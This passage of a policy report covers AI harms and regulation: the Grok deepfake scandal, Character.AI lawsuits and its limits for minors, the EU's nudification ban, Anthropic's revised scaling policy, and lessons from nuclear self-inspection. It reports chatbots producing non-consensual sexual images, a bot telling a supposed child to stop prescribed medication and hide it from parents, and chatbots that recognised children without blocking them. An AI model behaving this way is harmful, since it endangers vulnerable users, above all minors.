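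Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Reuters test since the order. In June, *Wired* found that Grok was still hosting explicit fakes of famous women, and xAI removed the links the magazine had found (International Business Times UK, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, 2026). Some of those fakes may have been older than the safeguards. In July the British MP Jess Asato, whom users had targeted after she criticised Musk, asked the High Court in London to order "effective and permanent technical measures" (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026).

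By 14 October, nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not announced even a provisional finding. The law limits what the regulator can do about images that a standalone chatbot makes, so its investigation covers X but not xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026).

The investigation uncovered a problem unrelated to the scandal. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), users who had not proved their age could sometimes open pornography that X meant to restrict, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom can find hidden harms because it can force companies to hand over information.

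### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and to imitations of celebrities. Lawsuits over the app also named Google as a defendant, which had hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology.

| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide after months of talking to a Character.AI bot |
| October 2024 | His mother sues; the company adds a pop-up about a suicide helpline and says it will change its models for minors |
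| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; the company announces a separate model for under-18s |
| September 2025 | More families sue; the FTC demands information from seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI |
| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | US senators introduce a bill to ban AI companions for minors |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s |
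| 25 November 2025 | The change takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect; Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits |

The first round of changes was not enough. In September 2025, campaigners from ParentsTogether Action (2025) talked to the bots using accounts they had set up as children's. They logged 58 instances of harm related to mental health. In one, a bot told the supposed child to stop taking prescribed medication and explained how to hide this from their parents.

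The second round went much further because it removed the activity the families had complained about. In a statement that Movieguide quotes, Character.AI cited news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) also mentions pressure from lawmakers and "a raft of lawsuits".

But no law required Character.AI to set this limit. California's law, Senate Bill 243, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. On the day he signed the law, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Character.AI's limit goes further than the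 law, and the company seems to have adopted it because it feared more lawsuits and tougher rules. It could presumably drop the limit if that fear faded. The terms of the settlements are not public, and no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused a death.

As with GPT-4o, some users opposed the change. In *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, Jones described the anguish of some of the teenagers the change was meant to protect. These teenagers have an obvious reason to lie about their age.

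Whether the limit works depends on how well Character.AI can tell who is under 18. The company has disclosed little about how it estimates age, and nobody outside it seems to have tested the system. The closest evidence comes from *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), a study of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, whose policies generally exclude children under 13. Researchers sent these chatbots scripted messages, and wrote the children's messages with the spelling of a child aged five, seven, nine or eleven.

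When a message gave the user's age or school year, the chatbots estimated the age correctly 93–99% of the time. When messages only hinted at the user's age, such as by mentioning a television programme, accuracy rose from 19% to 42% as the conversation went on. But none of the chatbots blocked a user it had identified as a child. Some insisted the user was not a child while replying with emojis and slang.

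These companies could have enforced their own rules much better than they did. California's law may give them a reason not to check users' ages, because its extra duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. Colorado has tried to close this gap with a 2024 amendment to its privacy law, which also covers platforms that "willfully disregard" a user's age (Georgetown Law, 2025).

### Which harms the new European rules cover

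The Grok scandal also helped to change European law. In November 2025, before the scandal, the European Commission had proposed postponing parts of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. During negotiations on that proposal, legislators added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The final law included the ban and delayed several other rules.

| Rule | Original date | New date |
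|---|---|---|
| Ban on making sexual images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems such as hiring and credit-scoring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

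The ban covers harm that anyone can recognise in a picture, while the rules that legislators postponed mostly cover hidden harm, such as bias in credit scoring. Anger over Grok did not cause the delay, which industry had sought and the Commission had already proposed, but it did not create comparable pressure to keep the original dates either. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release, the delay leaves time to prepare technical standards. The same law lets companies process personal data when they strictly need it to find and correct bias, which could reduce some hidden harm.

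The ban covers more than Grok. It applies to any system that people could foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such images if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Enforcement of the EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools has started badly. The day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The week before, 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

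*Ten Ways Policymakers Should Respond to the Grok Bikini Fiasco* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, pointed out that such websites had operated for years with little attention. ITIF thought it impractical to eliminate them and suggested persuading payment processors, advertisers and hosting companies to stop serving them. This could reach obscure sellers that have no reputation to lose.

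Europe may also have had adequate rules already. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) argues that the EU's existing law on large online platforms should have helped prevent the scandal. The Commission opened an investigation under that law on 26 January.

### Anthropic's rewritten pledge

Companies sometimes offer detailed public commitments in place of law. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause the development of more capable models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version without that pledge.

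Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone while less careful rivals continued could make the world less safe. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous enough to trigger the stricter safeguards, and that one company could hardly provide some of those safeguards alone. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises regular public reports on risk.

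Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thought that Anthropic had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its current products do.

Anthropic's reasoning makes sense, but it would justify abandoning almost any voluntary safety promise. Keeping such a promise hurts a company most when its rivals are moving fast, which is also when the public most needs the company to keep it. A law that binds every developer largely removes this problem. Anthropic still delayed a model in November after dropping the pledge, but it could choose when to slow down and for how long.

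California has made such promises partly binding. Under Senate Bill 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### How the nuclear industry came to inspect itself

Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI, wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants. Operators run American plants more cautiously today partly because of a public backlash. On 28 March 1979, a stuck valve and operators' mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people living nearby. But many thousands of people fled, and opposition to nuclear power surged. A presidential commission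 blamed the industry's training and management more than its equipment.

By the end of the year the electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. INPO sends teams, including experienced staff from other plants, to watch how a plant runs and grade it. It keeps its reports confidential but discusses the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the executives with the worst plants have to face their peers.

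In 1980 the typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns, and by the late 1990s it had fewer than one a year. The drop wasn't all due to INPO, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident. Inspectors also missed damage for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through a reactor's lid.

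If the third view were right, we would not expect this history. People were angry about a visible accident that injured almost nobody, but the resulting inspections checked for faults the public would never have noticed.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by Joseph Rees, explains why the companies cooperated. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them, so each company had a reason to worry about the others' safety. Most held regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by sharing their mistakes. A company that ignored INPO also risked having to deal with the regulator, which could close a plant, as it did in 1987 after finding that operators at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty.

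Most of these conditions are missing in AI. The companies compete for the same customers, so one company's scandal can help another. No American agency licenses AI models or can withdraw them the way the nuclear regulator can close a plant. Engineers agree on what counts as an unplanned shutdown, but there is no agreed way to count a chatbot's failures. The Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies founded in 2023, shares safety research but does not inspect its members.

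However, the companies may be starting to share a reputation. Much of the anger in 2026 was about AI in general, and a disaster at one company could bring restrictions on all of them. This may help explain why Altman and Musk responded favourably when Amodei called for a slower pace.

### Congress and the 2026 elections

Congress could create a regulator with the power to stop a dangerous model, but it has not done so. In September 2026, around the time of the resignations at Anthropic and OpenAI, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to the magazine *Reason*, Casar said in November that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

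Anthropic has circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, whereas the nuclear regulator can order a plant to close without going to court. Safety campaigners called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main one before Congress. The bill would also override some state laws, although Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

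The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 already covers a harm like Grok's. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Removal helps only after somebody has posted a picture, and the law may not cover the bikini images that Reuters' reporters got from Grok.

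In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and will take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. These are mostly harms that voters can see. Transformer, an AI policy publication, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that campaign groups backed by the AI industry did poorly and those favouring safety did well. It thought strong legislation had become much more likely. A bill would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto.
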